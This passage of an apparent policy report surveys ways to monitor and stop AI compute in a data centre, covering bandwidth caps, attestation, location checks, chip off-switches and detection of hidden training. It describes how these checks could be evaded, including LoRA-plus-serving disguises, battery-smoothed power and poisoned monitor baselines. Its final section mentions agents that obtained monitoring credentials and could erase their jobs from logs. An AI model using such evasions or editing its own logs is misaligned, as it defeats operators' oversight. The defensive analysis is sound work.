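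Scher and Thiergart work through an example based on Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on accelerators in groups of 128. Each group had to send and receive about 812 gigabytes of updates every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. The same group needs about 85 kilobytes per second to serve text, roughly 1.5 million times less.

Most of that gap can't be relied on, because training methods can reduce communication. Scher and Thiergart assume that a cheat could make the updates 100 times smaller and exchange them 100 times less often, which brings the requirement down to 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second, which is about a hundredth of what the cheat would need but still enough for text.

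At the example site, each rack can be a group. Each update for the trillion-parameter model is 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Even with both hundredfold savings, one exchange at 1 megabit per second would take 44 hours. If each step processed 16 million tokens, as Llama's did, the run would need 12,500 exchanges, which would take about 63 years. A single rack working alone could finish in about 53 years, so linking the racks would not speed up the run.

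Someone trying to cheat might instead put different layers of the model on different groups and pass intermediate results between them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such a run would process 12.5 tokens per second under their limit, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression, compared with about 2.6 million for Llama's training.

The limit has to cover every path between racks, including the storage and management networks. A single 1-gigabit management port could carry a thousand times the permitted traffic. Scher and Thiergart also suggest enclosing each group in a metal cage to block signals from hidden radio transmitters.

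Text services would lose little speed, but loading the example model into a rack at 1 megabit per second would take 93 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a physical switch that restores full speed occasionally, for instance once every 48 hours. A training run could use those periods to exchange updates, so it would be safer to restore full speed only for inbound traffic and keep the outbound limit in place. Services that generate images or video may not fit within the limit. Legitimate large-scale training is impossible in a restricted hall, so the operator has to decide which halls will only serve models.

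Training methods are improving quickly enough to put any fixed bandwidth limit in doubt. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) gives the bandwidth needed to train a 5-billion-parameter model across two data centres while keeping the accelerators busy 95 per cent of the time. With one-second steps, the conventional method needs 198 gigabits per second, while the new one needs 3.3, or 0.84 with compressed updates. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports training experiments over links of 100 and 200 megabits per second. All these rates are far above 1 megabit per second, and larger models need more. But 0.84 gigabits per second would fit under the example site's outbound cap, so the cap would not stop the site from helping to train a small model elsewhere.

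Harack and colleagues plan for the worst case, in which training across many data centres loses very little efficiency. Another way to get around the limit is to use most of the computing to generate training data, which each rack can do by itself.

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of their scheme as high and expect development to take less than two years. However, they present their numbers as illustrative and cite no test of the complete scheme. Until someone builds the switch, an operator could get much the same effect by unplugging a hall's fabric cables and leaving one slow link to each rack.

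### Halls, doors and chip inventories

Giving each tenant its own hall simplifies most of these measures. Staff can disconnect one tenant without affecting another, and an inspector can examine one tenant's equipment without seeing a competitor's. The cables that join the halls' fabrics can meet at a patch panel in a locked, monitored room. Staff would plug them in for a training run that needs several halls and unplug them afterwards.

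The drawback is that a tenant needing 3,000 accelerators leaves 2,000 idle in its hall, which costs $144,000 a day at the rental price given earlier. Smaller tenants could share a hall if each had a locked cage with its own switches and busways.

Inspectors also need to know that the accelerators in the operator's declared inventory are the ones in the building. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that inspectors record the chips' identifiers during visits and compare them with the inventory. It cites the IAEA's tamper-evident seals on containers of nuclear material as a precedent. At the example site, similar seals could go on rack doors and on the cabinets that hold the optical splitters.

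Checking 300 accelerators at random would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing a problem if 500 of the 50,000 were missing. If only one rack's worth were missing, the chance would fall to about 35 per cent. It is better to count all 695 or so racks, which takes a few hours, and to sample the accelerators inside them.

Scher and Thiergart would rely on cameras between visits, mainly to make sure that declared chips don't leave. This is easier if equipment can enter and leave only through one loading dock, with a camera and a guard who checks serial numbers. A full rack weighs more than a tonne, but someone could wheel out a single server on a trolley. Cameras should also cover the boundary rooms and patch panels, where someone could reconnect a cable in seconds.

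Legitimate repairs make it harder to keep the records accurate. Cankaya and colleagues cite Meta's experience of roughly one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 accelerator-hours, which would mean about 24 a day at the example site. Not every failure requires a new accelerator, but parts will enter and leave the site daily. At each replacement, staff should record the serial numbers of the old and new parts, and keep the failed part in a locked store until someone has matched it to the inventory.

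## Choosing chips, servers and firmware

An operator can use a serial number to confirm that an accelerator is in its rack, but checking remotely that its firmware is genuine requires a chip with a secret key inside it. Nobody can add that key after manufacture, so the operator has to order chips that already have one.

### From a key in silicon to a signed report

Remote attestation relies on a chain of checks that starts at the factory:

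1. The manufacturer sets fuses in the chip to store a private key unique to that chip, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The chip signs messages with the private key, and anyone with the certificate can check the signatures.
2. Each time the chip starts, permanent code checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware before running it. Engineers call this secure boot. Some chips also have rollback protection, which rejects old firmware versions.
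3. The chip calculates a hash of its firmware and settings.
4. A verifier, which may be a computer in the control room or a service on the internet, sends a random number. The chip signs the hash together with that number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the manufacturer's reference value for that firmware version.

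Similar checks are common outside AI. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that Google uses them to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and that many video games use them to prevent cheating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the chain on Nvidia's H100 accelerator, from fused keys through secure boot to attestation reports.

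Nvidia now runs the last step as a service called Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia, a program on each server collects signed measurements from the GPUs and sends them to the company's attestation service. The service compares them with reference values created with each firmware build and returns a pass or fail, daily or on demand. Fleet Intelligence offers attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on older Hopper chips, which include the H100.

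The example site's accelerators resemble the GB200, a Blackwell product, so they would qualify. But the site cannot reach Nvidia's service once responders cut the outside connections, so the operator also needs a verifier inside the building.

### What attestation shows about a workload

A valid report shows that a genuine chip was running approved firmware when the verifier asked, but not what job the chip was doing, because a training run and a chat service can use the same firmware.

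The chain covers the job only if the server extends it to the software it runs. Petrie and Aarne describe a method for this that the company EQTY Lab is developing. Hardware keys in the processor and the GPU sign a record of the software that the server loads first, and a temporary key signs any code and data that it loads later. An auditor who receives the full logs can confirm which program ran on which data. But the auditor still has to examine the program to learn what it does, so the developer has to either disclose the program or agree on an automated check.

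Attestation also leaves out any machine that doesn't take part. An operator could supply valid reports for nine halls and train an undeclared model in the tenth. Finding the 5,000 accelerators missing from the reports requires the rack count and the network's flow records. Petrie and Aarne point out that attestation doesn't prevent anyone from running different software either.

Large training runs are a further problem. In April 2025, Nvidia's Confidential Computing, the feature that protects and attests to a job on a GPU, did not yet support jobs spread over several servers. A year later, Ansari still considered this the main limitation, but relied on the 2025 work. Nvidia had said wider support was coming. A buyer should ask for a demonstration of the feature on at least one full rack.

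### Location checks by signal delay

A location check needs the least new hardware. A landmark server at a known place sends the accelerator a random number, the accelerator signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 1 millisecond, the accelerator is at most 150 kilometres from the server.

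The real distance is usually shorter because switches add delay and light in fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which reduces the 150 kilometres to 100. Delay can only make the accelerator seem farther away, so a fast reply proves that the key is nearby, but a slow one doesn't prove that anyone has moved the chip. Each extra millisecond the chip takes to prepare its reply adds 150 kilometres to the limit.

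Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. That many servers may be enough to tell which country a chip is in. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* gives an accuracy of about 50 miles (80 kilometres). To guarantee that a chip is within that distance, a landmark must receive its reply within about 0.53 milliseconds, the time light takes to travel 80 kilometres and back, so every site would need a landmark nearby.

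Nvidia has already deployed a form of location verification. TechInformed, relaying Reuters, reports that the company's monitoring program estimates location partly from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reports that Nvidia planned to offer the feature first on Blackwell chips, because they have stronger attestation, and was examining options for older generations. By the end of November 2026, the program, called Fleet Intelligence, covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

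In March 2026, Nvidia's trade association called such requirements untested and potentially infeasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed his account, which appears in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia's own deployment largely settles whether the software can work, but it doesn't show how well the software works when someone is trying to hide the chips.

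At the example site, location checks would help find accelerators that someone had shipped abroad. They wouldn't detect a server moved to a warehouse across town, so they can't replace the cameras and inventory.

### Licences that expire

Licensing can stop a chip because the chip needs regular permission to keep working, whereas a location check can only report a problem. In the version that CNAS calls offline licensing, an authority issues a signed licence for a certain amount of computation. The chip counts its operations, and when it has used up the allowance it slows down or stops until it receives a new licence.

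Petrie and Aarne think that modified firmware could make accelerators already in service request occasional authorisation. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, likewise note that hardware-enabled mechanisms don't always need new hardware, because a firmware or driver update can build on existing features such as secure boot. The nearest commercial equivalent is Intel On Demand, which uses licences to unlock features of Intel's processors. Ansari thinks that licensing is achievable in the near term if it builds on existing security hardware, but that it needs more research before it could resist a determined state.

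The licence period determines how quickly the authority can stop a chip. With 24-hour licences, a chip keeps running for 12 hours on average after the authority decides not to renew, and for up to 24. To meet the example site's five-minute limit for stopping a workload, each chip would need a new licence every five minutes. Any interruption to the licensing service longer than that would then halt all 50,000 accelerators, at a cost of $150,000 an hour in lost computing. Licences are therefore better suited to stolen chips or an operator who refuses to cooperate than to an incident that develops in minutes.

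To stop an agent, an expired licence has to stop the chip completely. A RAND scheme that Ansari describes would instead let the chip continue at 1 per cent of its performance. That would stretch the example model's 28-day training run to more than seven years. But one copy of the finished model on eight accelerators could still produce about 40 tokens a second, which is fast enough for a conversation or for an agent to keep working.

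### Off-switches built into the chip

Someone who gets past a single licence check in firmware has unlocked the whole chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes spreading thousands of small, independent "security blocks" across the chip. Each one controls a simple but essential function, such as addition or the routing of data, and works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
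2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuit and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip, and the chip's results become useless.

An unauthorised user would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The chip also holds no secret to copy, because the authoriser keeps the private key. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion.

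The starting allowance of zero would be useful after a shutdown, because nobody could restart the accelerators without new licences. But a legitimate restart after a power failure would also have to wait for new licences.

Each request sends about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, and Petrie acknowledges that operators may worry that stolen data could be hidden among them. The whole example site would send 500 megabytes per renewal. With two renewals a day, smuggling out the 1,000-gigabyte model this way would take at least 1,000 days. With renewals every five minutes, it could take only seven days, which is another reason not to use very short licences.

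Petrie's design has not been built. Building it would need a chip designer's cooperation, and it can't be added to chips already sold. A flaw in the blocks could also stop legitimate work.

### The Princeton prototypes

Forzani's Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (2026), describes a different approach, in which the chip runs normally until a trusted outside monitor sends it a 64-byte command. A small circuit inspects data on its way to memory, at a point invisible to the operating system and the AI model. When it recognises the command, it checks a secret key and a counter that prevents anyone from reusing an old message, then disables or throttles the chip.

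Forzani built the circuit as a detailed hardware description and tested it with two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, both far simpler than a commercial accelerator. The circuit accepted genuine commands, rejected repeated ones and switched correctly between states. Checking a command took about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a millionth of a second at the speed of an Nvidia A100. The circuit would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area.

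Forzani also tried to hide the command in ordinary-looking sentences so the model would not notice it. This worked less well, because statistical analysis could pick out the sentences, and the program that decoded them left a recognisable pattern of activity.

The speed makes little practical difference at the example site, where detection and the decision take up to 25 minutes. It matters more that Forzani's chip keeps running if someone blocks the command, while Petrie's stops when its allowance runs out. Forzani's approach is therefore a better fit for a building whose operator controls the network, and Petrie's for chips that may have gone missing.

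A follow-up paper, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026), studies ways to slow the chip instead of stopping it. Ma and Forzani simulated an A100 running typical language-model calculations and restricted parts of its memory system. Multiplying the delay of the chip's shared cache by eight cut the speed of generating answers by 80 per cent, but the speed of reading prompts by only 3 per cent. Shrinking the cache to an eighth of its size did almost exactly the reverse, slowing prompt reading far more than answer generation. Slowing both stages would therefore take at least two controls.

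Each control needs at most about 10,000 one-bit storage cells. For the controls that slow prompt reading, performance settled within 5,000 to 80,000 cycles. At the A100's clock speed, 80,000 cycles is about 57 microseconds, so the paper's figure of 50 milliseconds seems to be an error. The experiments covered only serving models, and the effect on training is unknown. All these controls would require new chips.

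### Guarantee processors and sealed enclosures

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose sealing each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler "guarantee processor", which would handle all data and instructions passing in or out.

The guarantee processor could count a training run's operations, combine its count with those from other accelerators, and sign a statement that the total was below an agreed limit. The statement would show an inspector that the developer had kept to the limit, without revealing the model or the exact total. The processor could also enforce rules set by either the owner or a group of governments, for example by blocking large unlicensed runs. The chip might also stop working unless the owner installed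 updates regularly, perhaps every three months.

Developers have built a prototype that takes detailed power measurements, but the full system remains a research project. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. They aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027. That target looks out of reach, because in April 2026 Ansari still rated the idea as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. He also notes that nobody has published how much performance is lost when all of an accelerator's data passes through another processor.

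Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent would be acceptable in typical cases, 5 per cent if regulations required the system, and 20 per cent with high-level political support. For the example site's $1.5 billion worth of accelerators, these increases would be $15 million to $30 million, $75 million and $300 million respectively. The figures are targets rather than measured costs.

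For existing accelerators, part of the system could go in the spare drive slots and on the replaceable network cards described earlier. It could also go in the server's management module, which already reads power use and which staff can replace without changing the motherboard. However, the module isn't on the main data path, so its readings may be easier to falsify.

### Tampering

All these mechanisms fail if someone can extract a key or alter the circuit that checks it. CNAS says that commercial security features typically don't protect against a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Researchers have also found flaws in the protected areas of ordinary processors that an attacker could exploit without opening the machine.

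The protection needed depends on who might tamper with the equipment. At the example site, a hostile AI system or a tenant has no physical access, so secure boot and promptly installed updates address much of the risk. An uncooperative operator has unsupervised physical access, so outsiders would need seals, cameras or special enclosures to detect tampering.

A tamper-evident enclosure leaves traces that an inspector can find, while a tamper-responsive one erases its keys or disables the chip when someone tampers with it. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for an international agreement, as it is in IAEA inspections. Petrie and Aarne agree when the aim is to check past use. A promise about future use requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, because someone who no longer cares about detection could break a tamper-evident seal and keep using the chip.

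A few small security processors already have certified tamper-responsive enclosures, but accelerators give off much more heat and need frequent repairs. At the rate mentioned earlier, about 24 failures a day across 695 racks, an enclosure around a whole rack would have to be opened about every 29 days unless the operator left faulty parts in place.

| Mechanism | Furthest stage so far | Overhead | Can chips already sold gain it? |
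|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | In commercial use | Landmark servers and a small program on each server | Yes, if the chip has a protected key |
| Expiring licence in firmware | Similar product for ordinary processors | Little or no hardware; work stops if renewal fails | Probably, with firmware the manufacturer has signed |
| Embedded security blocks (Petrie) | Paper design | About 0.5 per cent of chip area | No |
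| Kill switch with outside monitor (Forzani) | Tested circuit description | Under one millionth of chip area | No |
| Guarantee processor and enclosure | Power-measurement prototype | Target of 1 to 2 per cent of cost in typical cases | In part |

### How long a new feature takes to spread

If staff restart one hall a day, they can update the firmware in all ten halls of the example site in ten days. But a feature built into the silicon spreads only as fast as the operator buys new chips.

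Suppose accelerators last five years, the operator replaces 10,000 of its 50,000 each year, and the first chips with an off-switch arrive two years from now. After one year of deliveries, 20 per cent of the fleet has an off-switch. Half the fleet has one after two and a half years, and all of it after five, so the operator retires the last old chip seven years from now. This is consistent with an estimate Ansari cites for the wider market, in which development takes 18 months to 4 years and the chips take another 4 years to spread.

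The feature spreads faster in a growing fleet. If the operator buys 30,000 accelerators a year and retires 10,000, 67 per cent of its fleet has the feature after two years of deliveries, compared with 40 per cent in the fleet of constant size. The share of computing power with the feature rises more quickly than the share of chips, because new chips are faster.

Off-switches on most of the fleet may still not be enough. When 80 per cent of the 50,000 accelerators have one, the other 10,000 could train the example model in about 140 days. The operator can reduce this risk by replacing two whole halls each year and disconnecting the older halls from the training fabric.

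### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia opposes hardware that would let anyone disable its chips remotely. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) argues that such controls create single points of failure for attackers to exploit, in chips that also run medical scanners and air-traffic radar. The company cites the Clipper chip, an American encryption device introduced in 1993 that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip. Nvidia accepts optional software that users control, but calls a hardwired switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control".

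The objection is strongest where one key controls many chips. The thousands of blocks in Petrie's design make the switch harder to bypass, but they don't help if someone steals the authoriser's key or destroys every copy of it. He suggests backups, different keys for different batches, and requiring several parties to approve each use, but leaves open who those parties should be.

This argument is weaker against remote shutdown in general. The example site already has breakers that can stop every accelerator. The operator controls those breakers and can inspect and repair them, but it can't repair a flaw in the silicon.

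The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the proposed Chip Security Act, replies that location checks are not kill switches. The software would measure a signal's travel time, could not read the workload, and would leave the chip running at full speed even if someone had moved it. This answer is convincing for location checks like those Nvidia has deployed, which need no change to the chip.

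But the reply covers only mechanisms that report, not expiring licences, Petrie's security blocks or the Princeton designs, which are all meant to stop or slow a chip. A guarantee processor that only signed statements would pass the test of not disabling anything, but it would still examine the workload's data. If regular updates were compulsory, it could also block the chip.

The reply also would not cover a location check linked to a licence, which would disable a chip in the wrong place. Foster plans to propose a similar measure next year that would require each advanced chip to verify an operating licence before it connects.

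Nvidia has changed its position on reporting. In December 2025, it described its monitoring software as optional and unable to change how a GPU works. According to CBS News, it announced in November 2026 that it would require some overseas AI cloud providers to use the software. The requirement is consistent with Nvidia's opposition to kill switches, but less consistent with its emphasis on customer choice.

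### What to require in the order

The example site doesn't need a kill switch in its first chips. Its breakers, management network and scheduler already give the operator ways to stop work, and the embedded designs are not ready to buy. The order should concentrate on features that help the operator check its hardware, and on keeping later options open:

- **A protected key in every accelerator.** The supplier provides a certificate and serial number for each one, so that staff can match them to the inventory.
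- **Secure boot and rollback protection.** These should cover the network cards and server management controllers as well as the accelerators.
- **Attestation for a whole training job.** The supplier demonstrates it on a 72-accelerator rack and states how much it slows the work.
- **An on-site verifier.** Attestation has to keep working when the outside connections are cut, so the supplier provides reference values with every firmware release.
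- **Support for location checks.** The supplier states how long the chip takes to answer and how much that time varies.
- **Power limits and resets that no workload can override.** Staff should be able to use both over the management network.
- **Firmware support for the planned life of the chips.** For the five-year fleet above, that means five years of security fixes, with a deadline for serious flaws.
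- **Disclosure of every remote control.** The supplier lists any function that can slow, lock or disable the chip, who can authorise it, and what happens if the chip loses contact.
- **Replaceable parts.** Network cards and management modules should come out without replacing the server, and each tray should have a free slot.

The contract should make final payment depend on a test at delivery. Before any tenant workloads ran, staff would request an attestation report from each of the 50,000 accelerators, compare the certificates with the supplier's list, and return any accelerators that failed.

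## Planning logs and measurements

An accelerator's signed report describes the state of its firmware at one moment. To work out later what the site was computing, investigators need stored records from every layer of the data centre and some assurance that nobody has altered them.

### What to record

| Layer | What to record | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Current and power at each UPS output, busway and rack; breaker positions | How much equipment was working, and did it really stop? |
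| Cooling | Flow and temperature in each loop | Does the heat match the reported power? |
| Accelerators | Utilisation, memory, power, temperature, clock speed, use of the arithmetic units | Which accelerators were busy, and did the work look like training? |
| Network | Sender, receiver, time and size of each transfer | Which machines worked together, and how much data left the site? |
| Job scheduler | Account, accelerators, start and end times, declared purpose | Who claimed to be running what? |
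| Access credentials | Log-ins, new accounts and keys, changes to permissions | Who could have started, changed or hidden a workload? |
| Model files | Fingerprint, size, reads, copies, and the job that wrote each file | Which model ran, and where might copies be? |

Scheduler and credential logs record which accounts were used, but a skilled intruder may be able to edit them. Power and cooling readings are harder to fake but contain no information about who used the equipment. Investigators have to match the logs to the readings by time and place, so all equipment needs synchronised clocks, and each rack needs the same name in every system.

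Operators typically manage building and computing data separately, according to Frazão and Arnaud in *From the Cluster to the Circuit*. Frazão and Arnaud work for Equinix, a data-centre company that sells a way to combine the two kinds of data, but the problem they describe is real. The operators of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, collect machine logs together with readings from several thousand power and cooling sensors, according to *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026).

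Joining the records also creates a risk, because an intruder in the shared database could alter both sides of a comparison. The example site therefore joins copies of the records and keeps the originals in separate stores.

### Data volume and retention

Suppose each accelerator reports 100 measurements a second at 8 bytes each:

*50,000 × 100 × 8 bytes = 40 megabytes per second = about 3.5 terabytes a day*

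That figure is before compression and excludes labels and time stamps. *Navigating Exascale Operational Data Analytics*, by Shin, Osborne and colleagues, reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee collects a similar amount at its supercomputing centre, 4.2 to 4.5 terabytes a day. Most of that, about 3.3 terabytes, comes from the storage system. The computers' power and temperature readings add 537 gigabytes, and the job scheduler adds only 11 megabytes.

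If the example site's storage system produces as much, the total is 6.8 terabytes a day, or 1.2 petabytes over the 180 days in the requirements. One copy needs 44 drives of 28 terabytes each, which cost €22,000 at the earlier price of €500 per drive, so storage cost is no reason to delete these records early.

Keeping data for 180 days is enough to reconstruct a 90-day training run if someone asks about it within 90 days of its end. For later questions, the site keeps one-minute averages of the accelerator measurements for five years, which take up 58 gigabytes a day, or 105 terabytes in total. The averages preserve the energy used but no longer show faster patterns that can distinguish training from serving. Scheduler, credential and model-file records are usually small enough to keep for the life of the site, except for the bulky record of every read and write.

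Oak Ridge also keeps its largest data streams in a live database for a week and in cheaper storage for five years, then archives them on tape.

### Estimating training compute

Investigators can estimate how much computation a training run used by multiplying four numbers:

*operations = accelerators × peak speed × utilisation × seconds*

For a 90-day run on the whole site, with a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per accelerator and 40 per cent utilisation, the result is:

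*50,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ = 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations*

The scheduler's log records how many accelerators a run used and for how long, and the manufacturer publishes their peak speed. Utilisation, here the share of that peak that the run achieved, is the hardest of these figures to establish. It can determine whether a run crosses a legal threshold such as 10²⁶ operations, which a US executive order used until January 2025. The table compares the 90-day run with the example model's 28-day run.

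| Assumed utilisation | 90-day run | 28-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.87 × 10²⁶ | 0.27 × 10²⁶ |
| 35 per cent | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 0.95 × 10²⁶ |
| 40 per cent | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 45 per cent | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 95 per cent | 8.3 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |

The 28-day run crosses the threshold at about 37 per cent utilisation, so an error of a few percentage points could change its legal status. The 90-day run stays above the threshold unless its utilisation is below about 11 per cent.

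The most likely mistake is to estimate computation from the standard utilisation reading on an Nvidia GPU, which is the share of time the chip was busy with anything. A chip can be busy 95 per cent of the time while doing only 40 per cent of the arithmetic it could, so using the first figure would more than double the estimate. The site should therefore also record how heavily each chip uses its arithmetic units.

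A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists peaks for Nvidia's A100 from 19.5 trillion operations a second with 32-bit numbers to 624 trillion with 8-bit ones. The figure for the example site assumes 16-bit numbers. If the run used 8-bit numbers at twice the peak speed and the same utilisation, it would total 7 × 10²⁶ operations.

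Interruptions also affect estimates of how much computation a training run used. Frazão and Arnaud cite Meta's training of Llama 3, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and spent 90 per cent of the time on effective training. For a 90-day run with similar interruptions, an investigator who measures utilisation only while the run is working but counts all 90 days will overestimate the computation by about a tenth.

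The model files provide a separate check. By the earlier rule of 6*ND*, 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations would train a trillion-parameter model on 58 trillion tokens. If the developer declared 20 trillion tokens, 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations are unexplained. There may be an innocent reason, such as failed experiments, but the developer should be able to show the files from those experiments.

Total energy is a weaker check, because the energy used per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. An operator can run the declared work with less energy than an inspector has to allow for, then use the difference for hidden work. In their A100 study, Kimpson and colleagues found a way to hide work equal to at least 41 per cent of the machine's capacity without changing the total energy. Their worst-case limit was 116 per cent, which can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work can use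 a faster number format.

Letting the inspector rerun the declared work, along with other restrictions, lowered the limit to 5.9 per cent. If the A100 figures applied to the example site's chips, that would still leave room for 5 × 10²⁵ operations there over 90 days, which is half the threshold.

### Telling training from other work

The compute estimate is useful only if investigators know which workloads were training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to identify training from nine counters built into Nvidia GPUs, including power, temperature and memory use, read once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, including 421 attempts to disguise training. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, and was more than 99 per cent accurate on ordinary workloads from GPU models it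 had not been trained on.

They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. It caught every disguise it had been trained on, but only 43 to 87 per cent of the hardest unfamiliar ones, whose designers had studied its inner workings. The most successful disguise mixed serving with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of training that changes only a small set of parameters. The classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguises spread over several GPUs, up to eight. That is encouraging for finding large runs, though nobody has tested the classifier on thousands of GPUs.

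The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work. If half the example site's accelerators were serving models, the classifier would wrongly flag about 765 of them at any given time. Staff would need to combine the results from all of a job's accelerators before acting.

A dishonest operator could also defeat the method by inventing readings or replaying old ones from a permitted workload. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their result holds only with a protected path for reading the counters, signed transmission and a verified monitoring program.

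An outside sensor avoids some of these conditions. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, and 680 traces of disguised training. Their classifier was 97 per cent accurate on ordinary work with models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power while the software updated the model's parameters.

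The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. Three of the four barely worked once the classifier had been trained on other disguises, but it detected the fourth, LoRA mixed with serving, only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. A rule for detecting the power dip raised that rate to at least 98 per cent.

Another approach is to learn what the declared work looks like and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on 23.4 hours of current readings from one H200. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second windows containing prohibited training and caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in gaps between serving, typically within 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. An alarm only means that the work was undeclared, which may have an innocent explanation.

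The recordings of declared work, called the reference, are the monitor's weak point. If an inspector forgets to record a declared workload, the monitor usually raises alarms almost constantly while that workload runs, and staff notice. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can stop detecting training without raising any extra alarms. In one test, adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm level made the monitor miss a hidden run entirely.

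An inspector therefore has to supervise the recordings and repeat them over several days. With a reference from a single session, the monitor flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. The inspector should also run known training occasionally to confirm that the monitor detects it. Kimpson warns that this test must closely resemble the training someone might hide, because the compromised monitor still caught ordinary training.

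Both current-probe studies used a single GPU, and scaling the method up to a data centre is difficult. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours per accelerator, a site with 50,000 accelerators would get about 5,700 false alarms an hour, although this rate is very uncertain because it is based on one alarm. Probes on all of them, sampling 10 million times a second at 2 bytes per sample, would produce a terabyte every second. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked nearly as well with 1/256 of the samples, but the site would still have to reduce the data locally. Storing 25 summary numbers per accelerator, as many as Kimpson used, every five seconds would take 173 gigabytes a day.

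### Detecting training from a building's power meter

Metering whole halls takes far fewer sensors. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for the repeating pattern that training produces in a facility's total power. Accelerators calculate together at high power, then exchange results at lower power, repeating this cycle about once a second. In simulations, the method followed the cycle as its speed drifted and detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1 per cent of windows without training.

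The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A billing meter that reports every 15 minutes would not show the rhythm. Even at 20 readings a second, a meter produces only 14 megabytes a day, which the example site can easily store.

Extreme variation in the amount of work per step was the only one of eight methods that was very effective at hiding the rhythm of training. The strongest version hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute windows, but Kimpson and colleagues still caught 87 per cent of the runs that used it within a day. In tests, training a small model equally well with that version took 93 per cent more computation, and it is unknown whether the increase is as large for a big model.

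A battery is a cheaper way to hide the swings in power draw. If it supplies the extra power during each calculation and recharges during each exchange, a meter upstream records a flat load. A meter between the battery and the computers, or on the battery itself, would reveal the swings. At the example site, the UPS output meters that confirm a shutdown can also do this. Sites with batteries inside their racks would need meters there too.

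The method also has trouble with innocent loads that repeat regularly, such as large batches of questions sent to a model, and nobody has tested it on measurements from a real data centre. Average power alone would still be a worse way to tell training from serving. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a cloud study in which training left about 3 per cent of the equipment's power capacity unused and serving left about 21 per cent, but a busier service could narrow that gap. At the example site, an alarm from either kind of classifier is weak evidence on its own, but it is a reason to check the scheduler's log.

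### When a system can edit its own logs

If an AI system can edit the scheduler's log, it can delete the record of its own job. The accelerators it is using then look idle to staff, and an alert rule that reads the same log doesn't trigger. Improving the rule doesn't help, because it still reads the altered log. This is a practical concern, because the agents in the July incident obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool.

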